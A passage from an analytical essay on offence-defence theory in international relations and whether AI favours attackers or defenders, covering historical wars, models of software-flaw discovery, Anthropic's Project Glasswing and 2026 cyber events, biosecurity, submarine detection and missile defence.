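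Defence still has the advantage in this example, because conquest costs more than protection. But a rival with $40 billion to spend can now attack when it could not before, while a rival with $100 billion could have attacked all along. The ratio measures how hard conquest is for a given amount of money, so we also need to know how much each side can spend to tell whether anyone is safe.

*Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (Van Evera, 1998) defines the offence-defence balance to include geography, a population's loyalty to its government, and whether other countries will aid a victim, as well as armies. Prussia's wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870 show why these other factors matter. The military advantages of the period were mixed, but Britain had withdrawn from continental affairs and Russia had lost interest in keeping the balance of power in the west, so Prussia could fight its neighbours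 one at a time. A cost ratio calculated only from the forces on each side would miss most of that change.

Van Evera also studies what leaders believe about the balance, because he expects a government that thinks conquest is easy to act as if it were. He calls a period "offence dominant" when conquest is easier than usual, because conquest is almost never easier than defence. If the term meant that conquest was easier than defence, Jervis's worlds 1 and 3 would hardly ever exist.

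Whichever definition we use, the balance can differ between pairs of states. The same tank is a greater threat to Israel, which is small and has much of its industry and population near exposed frontiers, than to the United States, which has a huge territory and oceans on two sides. In *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, Cogan and Panda study Taiwan's defence against China, looking at cost, territorial goals, how well each side uses its resources and how it employs its forces. They argue that drones can help Taiwan by causing losses and complicating Chinese logistics, but only if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and adapt its military doctrine. Their conclusion may not apply to drones on a land border.

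It also matters whether we mean a battle or a whole war, because a weapon that favours the defender in a battle can help an aggressor win a campaign. In the First World War, trenches and machine guns made it very hard to attack an enemy position, which helped Germany keep the large piece of France it had taken in the opening weeks. Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles in 1973 could only shoot at planes that came within range, but without them its attack on Israeli forces would have been impossible.

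### Why nuclear weapons count as defensive

Offence-defence theorists usually class nuclear weapons as favouring defence, even though nobody can reliably protect a city from a large nuclear attack. Van Evera says that thermonuclear weapons gave defenders an overwhelming advantage after 1945, because a state that can destroy its conqueror is almost impossible to conquer.

Jervis describes this as a triumph of deterrence and argues that its effects match those of a strong defence. Both sides can have a secure second strike at the same time. It was also cheap. When he wrote in the 1970s, the United States spent less than one per cent of its national income on deterring a direct attack. If one side spends heavily on weapons to destroy the other's missiles, the other can cancel the gain by spending much less on hiding or protecting them. Missiles that would survive a surprise attack also provide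 crisis stability.

This sense of the terms reverses the usual labels for weapons. A missile that can only destroy cities is defensive, because its owner can credibly threaten to use it only in retaliation for an attack on itself or its closest allies. A system that protects cities from such missiles may be offensive, as in the earlier example of missile defence.

This reasoning is better at explaining why the superpowers never attacked each other than how many weapons they built. Jervis saw no purely military reason for either side to match the other's increases once both could retaliate. He recognised that governments might still treat the number of missiles as a sign of resolve, or want to be able to fight a limited nuclear war, and the large Soviet build-up of the 1970s suggests that such motives were strong. For that reason it may be better to treat deterrence separately from defence.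 A state that relies on deterrence is safe because its rival fears the consequences of attacking, and it would be in great danger if the rival stopped being afraid.

### From easy conquest to war

Van Evera describes ten ways in which easy conquest makes war more likely. Most obviously, attacking is more tempting, because it takes fewer resources, succeeds more often and leaves the victim too weak to take revenge. States that aren't greedy may attack too, because they need their neighbours' territory or raw materials to defend themselves. States also fight harder to stop others from expanding, because a rival can use a small gain to make a bigger one.

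Easy conquest also makes it more urgent to act first. Suppose two states have 100 units of military strength each, and either could destroy 40 of the other's in a surprise attack. The attacker would then have 100 against 60, a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. The victim can still hold out if conquering a country takes 3 to 1, but has probably lost the war if it takes only 1.5 to 1. A slow change in relative strength can also leave one state able to conquer the other, so the commitment problem becomes more dangerous as conquest becomes easier.

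Easy conquest can also lead to war through its effects on diplomacy. A government that could lose everything in a short war keeps more secrets, which makes agreements harder to verify and military strength easier to misjudge. It also bargains harder, and may seize what it wants without warning and dare others to respond. States keep larger standing armies because there may be no time to call up reserves. General Joseph Joffre used this argument for a larger French standing army in 1913, warning that the fighting would be decided before reservists could arrive. States also buy more weapons suited to attack, which makes conquest easier still.

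These mechanisms are plausible, but Van Evera tests only part of each. He looks at whether easy conquest goes together with more war, and with things like expansion and arms races. He doesn't test whether those things lead to war, because he thinks most people agree that they cause trouble.

Fearon has questioned whether easier conquest makes war more likely overall. Suppose two equally strong states each hold half of a territory. If conquest is hard, the winner of a war might gain a tenth of the territory, but if conquest is easy, the winner takes all of it. Each state has an even chance of winning either war, so its average result is the same. But a government that dislikes risk should try harder to avoid the second war, because it could lose all its territory.

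Van Evera replies that the objection is logically sound but that there are very few historical examples of policymakers treating easy conquest as a reason for caution. This is a fair reply about conventional war, but nuclear weapons did make leaders cautious by making the worst outcome of a war much worse. That suggests Fearon has identified a real influence on governments, even if it rarely outweighed other influences before 1945.

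Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up a war that would be decisive for whoever wins with a war that favours whoever attacks first. Fearon's condition from the previous section deals with the latter. Suppose again that the two states are equally strong, but the one that attacks first fights as if its forces were *a* times as effective. Its chance of winning is

*a* / (*a* + 1).

When *a* is 1.5, the first attacker has a 60 per cent chance of winning and its opponent has 40. If war would inflict losses on each state worth only 5 per cent of what they are disputing, no peaceful division is stable once *a* is above about 1.22. If each state's losses would be worth 25 per cent, this happens only once *a* is above 3. The prospect of heavy losses can therefore keep the peace even when attacking first brings a large advantage.

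In this example the states' forces are fixed. In reality, a change in the balance also affects how much they arm, which may affect who would win. Trager (2024) extends a later model of Fearon's to study how outcomes change with the balance. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* begins with a single confrontation in which arms levels are already given, so the direct effect on war can be separated from the effect of an arms race.

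Offensive realists raise a more basic objection. They believe that states can never be sure what their rivals will want in future, so the safest policy is to become as powerful as possible. On this view, a government with strong defences still looks for chances to gain power. John Mearsheimer, the best-known offensive realist, supports this in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) by arguing that states often gain by attacking. He cites a study of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the side that started the war won 39 times.

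However, governments tend to start wars they expect to win, so a 62 per cent success rate in those wars is no evidence that an average attack would succeed. Glaser responds to offensive realism by arguing that expansion can make a state less safe, by provoking others to arm and ally against it, and that a government that only wants security should therefore often prefer restraint. The argument is convincing when a state can find security without expanding, but it doesn't apply to a government that wants power for other reasons.

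### The summer of 1914

The First World War is the theory's most famous example and one of its most awkward. Prussia had won its wars of the 1860s and 1870 quickly and with fairly few losses, and many Europeans expected the next war to be similar. Armies planned to attack at once, each thinking that by moving first it could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation and gain an advantage the enemy could never recover from. In 1984 articles, Van Evera and Jack Snyder called this enthusiasm for attacking the "cult of the offensive".

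They were wrong, because rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and trenches gave defenders a large advantage wherever an attack came, and railways let them bring up reinforcements faster than the invader could advance. Jervis thinks that if governments had understood this, they would have sent their armies to their own trenches, which would not have given anyone else a reason to attack. War might still have broken out, but there would have been more time to negotiate.

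Comparing the armies with the navies supports him. Naval commanders knew that submarines, mines and coastal guns made it hopeless to attack a fleet in its harbour. When war came, each navy prepared to defend itself, while the armies rushed towards each other. The armies and navies served the same governments in the same crisis, so political differences can't explain why they behaved so differently.

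But it is less clear that the cult of the offensive caused the war. Keir Lieber argued in *The New History of World War I and What It Means for International Relations Theory* (2007) that German leaders expected a long and bloody war and chose it anyway. The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, feared the consequences. Germany's fear of Russia's growing strength could also explain the war, even if its leaders did not underestimate the strength of defence. Scott Sagan had already pointed to alliances as a reason for offensive plans. France needed Russia to attack Germany early, and a Russian army that could only defend itself would have been little help.

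Lieber also doubts that technology determines the balance in the way the theory requires. In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) he examined railways, the new artillery and small arms of the nineteenth century, tanks and nuclear weapons, and found that they had much less effect on politics and war than offence-defence theory predicts. Railways, for example, helped defenders in 1914, but Prussia had used them to concentrate its armies for the attacks of 1866 and 1870, and British officers in India saw them as a means of invasion.

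The First World War is a problem for premise 2, because defence was very strong in 1914 and war broke out anyway. Supporters of the theory can reply that leaders believed offence had the advantage, but that implies a defensive advantage protects the peace only when leaders know about it. A government that kept its best defences secret might survive an attack it had done nothing to prevent.

### The fall of France

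After the trench warfare of the First World War, Britain and France in the 1930s expected defence to dominate again. Jervis thinks this reduced the security dilemma. Neither country felt it had to match every German arms increase or strike at the first sign of danger, and their forces posed little threat to Germany. If Germany had been content with its borders, everyone could have been secure behind fortifications.

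Germany was not content, so it looked for a way round the defences. After declaring war in September 1939, the British and French stayed mostly on the defensive while Germany conquered Poland. Three months into the war, the French prime minister thought that it was deadlocked and that whichever side attacked would suffer enormous casualties. In May 1940 German tanks came through the Ardennes, north of the main French fortifications, and France signed an armistice six weeks later.

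The Allies had more tanks than Germany, and Jervis cites the strategist Bernard Brodie's view that a concentrated French armoured reserve could have cut off the German advance and turned it into a disaster. This casts doubt on the obvious explanation for Germany's success, that tanks and aircraft had given attack the advantage. Stephen Biddle's *Rebuilding the Foundations of Offense-Defense Theory* (2001) argues more generally that how armies use their forces matters more than which weapons they have. In March 1918, for example, Germany broke through British trenches with largely the same kinds of weapons that had failed to break the deadlock for years, because its infantry had learned to move in small groups and use cover. In July 1944, a British attack with hundreds of tanks failed to break through deep German defences near Caen.

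Glaser and Kaufmann deal with this by assuming that both sides use their forces as well as they can, and treating military skill separately. That keeps the definition clear, but it makes the balance less useful for predicting wars. If the French would have held out with a better plan, a ratio calculated as if they had one would have wrongly implied that they were safe.

Van Evera notes that belief in defence can also help an aggressor, because states that think they can hold out alone help each other less and can be defeated one at a time. Poland's allies had a strong defensive line of their own, but it did very little for Poland. Germany's fortifications in the west also made it easier for Germany to expand in the east. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that once they were finished, the countries of Central Europe would realise that France couldn't enter German territory and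 would change their foreign policies.

False confidence in attack helped turn the crisis of 1914 into a war that some governments might have avoided. By 1940 Germany had already decided to attack, and false confidence in defence left France vulnerable.

### Testing the theory on more wars

Two wars can't show how well the balance explains war, since each had many causes. Van Evera also compares the balance with the amount of fighting among Europe's great powers over two centuries. His ratings of the balance combine military, geographical, social and diplomatic factors.

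| Period | Conquest in fact | Conquest as leaders saw it | War among great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Easier | Easier | High |
| 1816–56 | Harder | Harder | Low |
| 1856–71 | Easier | Easier | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Harder | Harder | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Harder | Easier | High |
| 1919–45 | Easier | Easier | High |
| 1945–1990s | Harder | Harder | Low |

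In every period, the amount of war matched how easy leaders thought conquest was. It also matched how easy conquest actually was, except in the period that ended with the First World War. If we leave out the open-ended period before 1792, three of the remaining seven periods had little war, and they are the same three in which leaders thought conquest was hard. If the ratings were shuffled at random, the two sets of three would coincide only once in 35 times.

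Van Evera calls the ratings his own estimates, and he knew which periods had been violent when he made them. He also had to decide how to combine conflicting beliefs. In the 1930s German leaders recognised the power of attack while other governments believed defence was stronger, and German leaders exaggerated how weak the alliances against them were. Van Evera treats these errors as cancelling out. But an average is a poor guide to who will start a war, because one government that thinks it can win is enough. He also rates the period of the Crimean War as low in warfare, although the war involved Britain, France and Russia. He blames it partly on unconditional British and French support for Turkey, which encouraged Turkish aggression.

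He reports that two other cases, ancient China and the United States since 1789, also support the theory. For China, he tests whether war became more common as conquest became easier. For the United States, he tests whether an unusually secure country fought less than others, and whether it fought more when its people felt vulnerable. These cases are useful because they don't depend on European politics, but they still rely on one scholar's judgement of how easy conquest was.

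Statistical studies have produced conflicting results. Karen Ruth Adams, in *Attack and Conquer?* (2003/04), examined attacks and conquests involving great powers between 1800 and 1997, and treated deterrence as a third possibility alongside offence and defence. She found that attack and conquest were more common when offence had the advantage. In *Offense-Defense Theory: An Empirical Assessment* (2005), Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney used data on wars and lesser armed disputes in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries and found little support for the claim that the balance affects how often states fight.

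More data of the same kind probably won't resolve this. A dataset may have thousands of observations, one for each country in each year, but if the balance changes only a handful of times in two centuries, those observations contain little more information about its effects than Van Evera's eight rows. Anything else that changed at the same time could explain why war became more or less common. The peace among great powers since 1945, for instance, coincides with nuclear weapons, permanent alliances and much more trade.

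### What premise 2 can rest on

The general claim that strong defence prevents war is weaker than its supporters suggest, because definitions vary, the statistics conflict and the historical evidence that fits it best depends on one author's ratings. A narrower claim is better supported: when both sides know that their forces would survive a surprise attack, neither has much reason to strike first in a crisis. The fleets of 1914 fit this pattern, as did the superpowers once they had secure second-strike forces. This narrower claim is also the version of premise 2 that defence-first strategists most need.

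That claim applies to governments that would attack out of fear. Strong defence may also discourage a government that would attack out of ambition, but that government will keep looking for a weak point, as Germany did in the 1930s. Better defences could remove much of the danger if Beijing and Washington mainly fear each other's AI, but if either wants dominance for its own sake, they only make an attack harder and give that government a reason to invest in ways around them.

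Another limitation of the theory is that its definitions mostly concern taking and holding territory, which is difficult and slow. This matters more for AI than it did for tanks. A state that wanted to stop a rival's AI project would only need to disable some data centres or steal a model, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage might get what it wanted by threats alone. The costs of attack and defence need to be compared separately for each aim, because defence could be strong against one and weak against another. For example, a state whose army could never reach the enemy's capital might already have hackers inside the enemy's power grid.

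## Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

Premise 3 is that governments and developers can steer AI so that defence is strong. They can't steer all of it. A patch for a software flaw, for example, shows attackers where the flaw was, and no policy can change that. But a government or company can decide who learns of the flaw first, and can pay people to fix it sooner.

The answer also differs between hacking, disease and nuclear weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, left open whether AI would help attackers or defenders more in cyberspace. Much more evidence has emerged since the report was published in February.

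### How the balance changes as both sides invest

The balance between attack and defence can change as both sides invest more, though people often treat it as a fixed property of a technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied this change in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* It matters for AI because software is easy to copy, so both sides may soon be able to put a hundred times as much effort into attack and defence.

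One of their models concerns an invasion across a border with ten crossings. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. The attacker can send at most one unit of force to each crossing, and only the force above twice the defender's strength there gets through. If both sides have one unit, the attacker sends all of it to one crossing, meets a tenth of a unit and gets 0.8 of a unit through. If both have three units, the attacker sends one to each of three crossings and gets 1.2 units through in total. But if both have five, the defender has half a unit at every crossing and nothing gets through.

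Extra investment by both sides helps the attacker as long as the defence has gaps, and helps the defender once the defence can cover everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France's fortifications in 1940 still had such gaps. If both sides had spent twice as much, France might have been able to extend its line along the Belgian border.

They find the same pattern in software. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each independently find a share p of them. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker can only use flaws that it found and the defender missed. On average there are

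100p(1 − p)

of these. That is about 1 when p is 0.01, 25 when p is 0.5, and about 1 again when p is 0.99. AI tools that raise p from 1 per cent to 50 make the program much easier to attack, and tools that raise it from 50 per cent to 99 make it safe again.

The formula assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find before anyone can use it. If they fix only a share r of them in time, the number open to attack becomes 100p(1 − rp).

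| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders fix all they find | Defenders fix half | Defenders fix 12 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 75% | 19 | 47 | 68 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 | 87 |

If defenders fix half or less of the security flaws they find, better tools keep favouring attackers no matter how good the tools get, even though defenders have the same ones.

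Unequal access to a new tool can matter even more. If defenders get it first and fix half of 100 flaws, while attackers can still find only 1 per cent of them, an average of 0.5 flaws are open to attack. If attackers get it first and can find half the flaws, while defenders fix only 1 per cent, the average is 49.5.

Programmers also keep adding flaws. If a program gains 24 a year and each goes unfixed for a month, the program has two unfixed flaws at any time, or twelve if each goes unfixed for six months. AI that writes more code could add flaws faster, but developers can also use AI to check code before releasing it, when attackers usually can't see it.

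Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that defenders could do better than the simple model predicts if both sides use similar AI tools. The two sides would then tend to find the same flaws, so attackers would find fewer that defenders had missed. This helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find, because widely known flaws that nobody has repaired are the easiest to attack.

### Software flaws in 2026

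In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic did not release it to the public. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to partners such as Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The partners soon had many flaws to fix. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

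In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes Glasswing as "differential access", meaning defenders get a dangerous capability before others do.

The head start was short. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits, the programs that take advantage of them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

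In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of skill at building exploits. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, while OpenAI's standard GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Epoch AI explains that some people who thought the two models were equal had tested an early version of Mythos Preview. The British government's AI Security Institute also found a significant improvement in simulated attacks with many steps, reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

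It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than their 2025 average. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, and Epoch AI notes that older models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on them. If so, both defenders and attackers could have started earlier.

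Patching software flaws is now slower than finding them. Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to report flaws more slowly. In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic would not release details.

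The numbers have improved since then, but not by much. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November it listed 37,966 possible flaws, of which Anthropic had reported 5,087 to maintainers. Maintainers had patched 629 of those reported, or 12 per cent. This is the patch rate in the last column of the table above, where better tools mostly help attackers.

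That comparison is too pessimistic in some ways. Many of the reports were recent, and maintainers will fix more of the flaws in time. Some flaws are also less dangerous than they first appear. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws that both it and maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 per cent that way. But a patch only protects people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't show how many have.

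Companies that fix their own code are much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses used another Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

The best evidence that defenders can reach the safe end of the curve comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, and its maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in it. If more software were in this condition, attackers with the best AI would have little to find. But most software is maintained much less carefully than curl.

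### The PHP emergency

The programming language PHP runs on about 70 per cent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a server. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did.

The repair took a long time, which makes this less clearly a success for defenders. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that a security audit had found one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's developers knew of it but feared that any fix would break other software, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use it to run code. Fixing both flaws became urgent when a researcher at the security firm Calif reported them on 11 August 2026, and the fix came out 71 days later.

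OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. This supports Garfinkel and Dafoe's suggestion that people with similar tools make similar discoveries. It also means an attacker with those tools could probably have found the flaws during the 71 days.

Shortly before the fix was due, Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working, and another company, Chainguard, released software containing the fix early. This gave attackers a chance to study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Researchers at Cisco estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch, since many run versions of PHP that its developers no longer update.

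Even so, nobody had reported mass attacks in the first few days, up to 26 October, though attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Some organisations had protected themselves by taking their websites offline. A shop can do this for a day, but the defence isn't available to services that have to keep running, such as a power grid.

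### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

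A weak algorithm is harder to fix than a flaw in one program. Both ends of a connection have to switch to a new algorithm, and some old devices can't. If a state has been recording a rival's encrypted messages for years and then learns how to break the encryption, it can read those messages even if the rival switches algorithms.

The order in which people found out therefore matters a great deal. Three days before the announcement, the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to the newer standards. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a US briefing. China can also adopt the newer algorithms, because they are public, but it has to guess which of its old messages are at risk.

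Secrecy keeps the methods from criminals for now. It may not keep them from other states for long, since two American companies found weaknesses at about the same time and a Chinese laboratory might do so too.

### Which hackers matter

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that hacking favours the attacker and nine that it favours the defender. For example, attackers choose when and whom to strike, and need to succeed only once. But defenders design their own networks and can watch them, and an attacker may have to get through several layers of protection. Lohn concludes that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no single answer for all of cyber conflict.

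Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on who is attacking. Criminals can try the same exploit on a million websites and make money from the few hundred that have been slow to install a patch. Cheap AI could make such attacks much more common. That would be very costly, but it wouldn't help one great power disarm another.

A state planning a first strike has a harder task. It might need to disable a particular network of early-warning radars at a particular minute, and it would be in serious trouble if the attack failed. Defenders of such networks have large budgets and can keep them off the internet, so we can infer little about the networks' safety from the condition of ordinary websites. We can infer more about the safety of power grids and hospitals, which a state could attack to put pressure on a rival, and of commercial AI laboratories, whose work a rival might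 want to steal or sabotage.

Defenders of military networks can't rule out a breach, because they use some of the same operating systems and open-source software as everyone else, and a hostile state may have found a way in years ago. The best attacks on these networks are secret, so public evidence can't show whether AI has made nuclear command links less secure.

### Biology

AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen or help scientists develop a vaccine against it. So far, laboratory work has been a major obstacle for attackers without training. In a 2026 trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues asked 153 novices to work in a real laboratory on tasks resembling the steps for building a virus. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of those with AI completed the core tasks,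 compared with about 7 per cent of those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is reassuring about novices using the AI models of 2025, but less so about the present, because AI has improved greatly since then. The trial could also easily have missed a moderate effect, because so few people succeeded in either group. And a government or well-funded terrorist group could hire trained biologists, who might benefit more from the same advice.

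Defence may lag behind even if AI is equally good at designing pathogens and treatments, because only the treatments have to be proven safe. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Most of the time went on testing, and factories then had to make enough for everyone. AI can shorten some of this, but volunteers' immune systems still take weeks to respond to a vaccine.

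Delay is dangerous because infections can grow exponentially. If they double every week, one case becomes about 16,000 in 14 weeks. Detecting the outbreak four weeks earlier would leave one-sixteenth as many cases, but it requires monitoring for a pathogen that nobody has seen before. Many people may be infectious before any doctor notices something unusual.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea of covering every gap is useful for pathogens too, though they did not model them. A new vaccine usually covers one disease or a few related ones, and there are far too many possible pathogens to prepare one for each. Good masks and air filters work against a wide range of airborne diseases, including ones that don't exist yet. A country could therefore stockpile masks and improve its ventilation before an attack, without predicting which pathogen an attacker would choose.

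These measures would mostly protect people from terrorists, accidents and natural outbreaks. A contagious disease is a poor weapon for a first strike between great powers, since it acts more slowly than a missile, doesn't destroy submarines and may infect the attacker's own people. A state might secretly vaccinate its population first, but hundreds of millions of injections would be difficult to hide. Biological defence is valuable, but it does little to relieve a government's fear that a rival's AI will disarm it.

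### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

What matters most to that fear is whether AI could find missile submarines and mobile launchers.

In the OpenAI study *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. The following decade would bring roughly a century of normal progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, the science of finding them would be 50 years ahead of what anyone would have expected by the end of that submarine's working life.

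Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not a forecast, but researchers are already studying one route to it. Magnetic sensors can detect submarines' metal hulls, and sensors made with superconductors are very sensitive. Existing superconductors need extreme cold, which makes them awkward to use at sea. Scientists are using AI to look for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though they had no confirmed breakthroughs at the time of the study.

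Physics limits how much better sensors can help find submarines. A submarine's magnetic field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a sensor needs to be about a thousand times as sensitive to work at ten times the range. Even then, it has to distinguish the submarine's field from natural variation in the Earth's. Watching a whole ocean would probably take a great many sensors, which the other side could look for and destroy.

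An attacker also has to find nearly all of the other side's nuclear weapons. Suppose a state has five nuclear-armed submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 59 per cent chance of destroying all five, and a single surviving submarine could destroy dozens of cities. At 99 per cent for each submarine, the chance of destroying all five rises to 95 per cent. But the chances might not be independent, because a new sensor that revealed one submarine could reveal the rest. A state with only one kind of hiding place could therefore lose all its protection at once.

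Mobile missiles on land are easier to see from space but can move quickly. In the half hour a missile takes to arrive, a launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can move up to 30 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any launcher within 4 kilometres, the attacker would need about 56 warheads to cover that area. Roads and mountains would reduce the area in practice. If AI could follow the launcher continuously and redirect a warhead in flight, one or two might be enough.

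Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will make nuclear forces this vulnerable, because states can respond with countermeasures that cost much less than the systems they defeat. A crew can hide its launcher in a tunnel or under a bridge, or set out inflatable decoys for satellites to photograph. Lohn and Edward Geist reported in a 2018 RAND study, *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, that some experts expected AI's main effect to come from adversaries hacking or misleading it. An attacker that had to destroy every launcher would take an enormous risk by relying on a program that someone might have fooled.

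The argument from cheap countermeasures is strong when both sides know roughly what the other can do, but weaker if one side gets a century of military science in ten years and the other doesn't. Hiding from a new sensor usually requires knowing how it works, and a secret breakthrough might leave no time to find out. The safest countermeasures therefore work against many kinds of sensor, such as keeping a mix of submarines, mobile launchers and aircraft. Extra missiles also help, but buying them is a form of arms race.

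### Shooting down what survives

A state that destroyed most of its rival's missiles would still have to stop the rest. Garfinkel and Dafoe give a simple formula for this. If the attacker launches A missiles, the defender fires D interceptors, each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that gets through has a probability Q of hitting, the expected number of hits is

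QA(1 − P)<sup>D/A</sup>.

Suppose Q is 1, interceptors work 90 per cent of the time, and the defender fires two at each missile. One missile in a hundred gets through, so 100 missiles produce one hit on average and 400 produce four. Doubling both sides' forces doubles the damage. Unlike the software curve, this one doesn't start to fall as forces grow, because the defender can't easily launch large numbers of interceptors without them interfering with one another.

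Between nuclear powers, this helps deterrence. To keep the expected number of hits from a 400-missile attack to 0.04, the defender would need 1,600 interceptors. If each missile also released ten decoys that the defender couldn't distinguish from the warhead, it would need 17,600. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for defence against long-range missiles.

AI could change this by making it easier to tell warheads from decoys, which is difficult in space because light and heavy objects travel at the same speed there. It might also make interceptors much cheaper. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones are a more promising case for the defender, since a large swarm could hover around a ship and stop attackers from every direction. This might protect a ship or a base, but small drones can't hover in space to block a warhead.

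A much more effective first strike would make missile defence easier, because few missiles would be left to intercept. An attacker might also try to block the launch of the surviving missiles by hacking the links that carry the order. Pruet and colleagues list broken encryption as another danger, since an enemy who could read or forge messages might cause confusion in a crisis. The December discoveries are a reason to give commanders several separate ways to communicate, though they don't show that anyone can attack nuclear forces in these ways.

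### What policy can change

AI that can find a flaw for a defender can also find it for an attacker. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) treat AI as generally neutral between attack and defence. They argue that the balance depends heavily on who gets access, how developers release their models and what safeguards they add. They also think attackers often have a natural advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything.

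Early access is the easiest of these to control while only a few companies have the best models, but it only gives defenders more time. An extra six months of access is of little use to a hospital with nobody to install patches. In October 2026 Anthropic expanded its scheme to let qualifying security professionals apply for one of three levels of access. Wider access protects more organisations but also gives thieves more places to steal that access from.

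The speed at which software flaws are fixed is a better target. Project Glasswing began with $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, far less than Anthropic committed in credits for using the model. Some of the credits can pay for writing patches, but if human reviewers and maintainers are the bottleneck, giving them a larger share of the funding would probably make software safer. Anthropic has since said it will shift its support towards fixing flaws and getting patches installed. Governments could also pay maintainers, or require suppliers of critical equipment to keep updating it. A later section discusses wider programmes to speed up defensive technology.

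To guard against a first strike between the United States and China, the most useful spending is on submarines, decoys and command links that would survive an attack. Technology already favours hiding forces over finding them, though that advantage may not last, and governments can buy most of what they need without waiting for better AI. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's breakthrough. Having several ways to retaliate would give it that time.

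Policies that make one country safer can also widen the gap with its rival. When maintainers patch Linux, they protect Chinese servers as well as American ones. But until a patch exists, whoever knows about the flaw has an advantage. By November, Anthropic's models had found more than 30,000 possible flaws in open-source software that the company had not yet reported to anyone who could fix them. Anthropic may not intend to use them, but a Chinese official might reasonably see the list as a stockpile of weapons.

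## Whether rivals can tell defence from offence

Premise 4 holds that rivals can see that a defence is a defence. Anthropic's list of unreported software flaws is a hard case for this premise, because the Chinese government cannot tell from the list alone whether the Americans mean to fix the flaws or exploit them.

### Why it matters when defence is already strong

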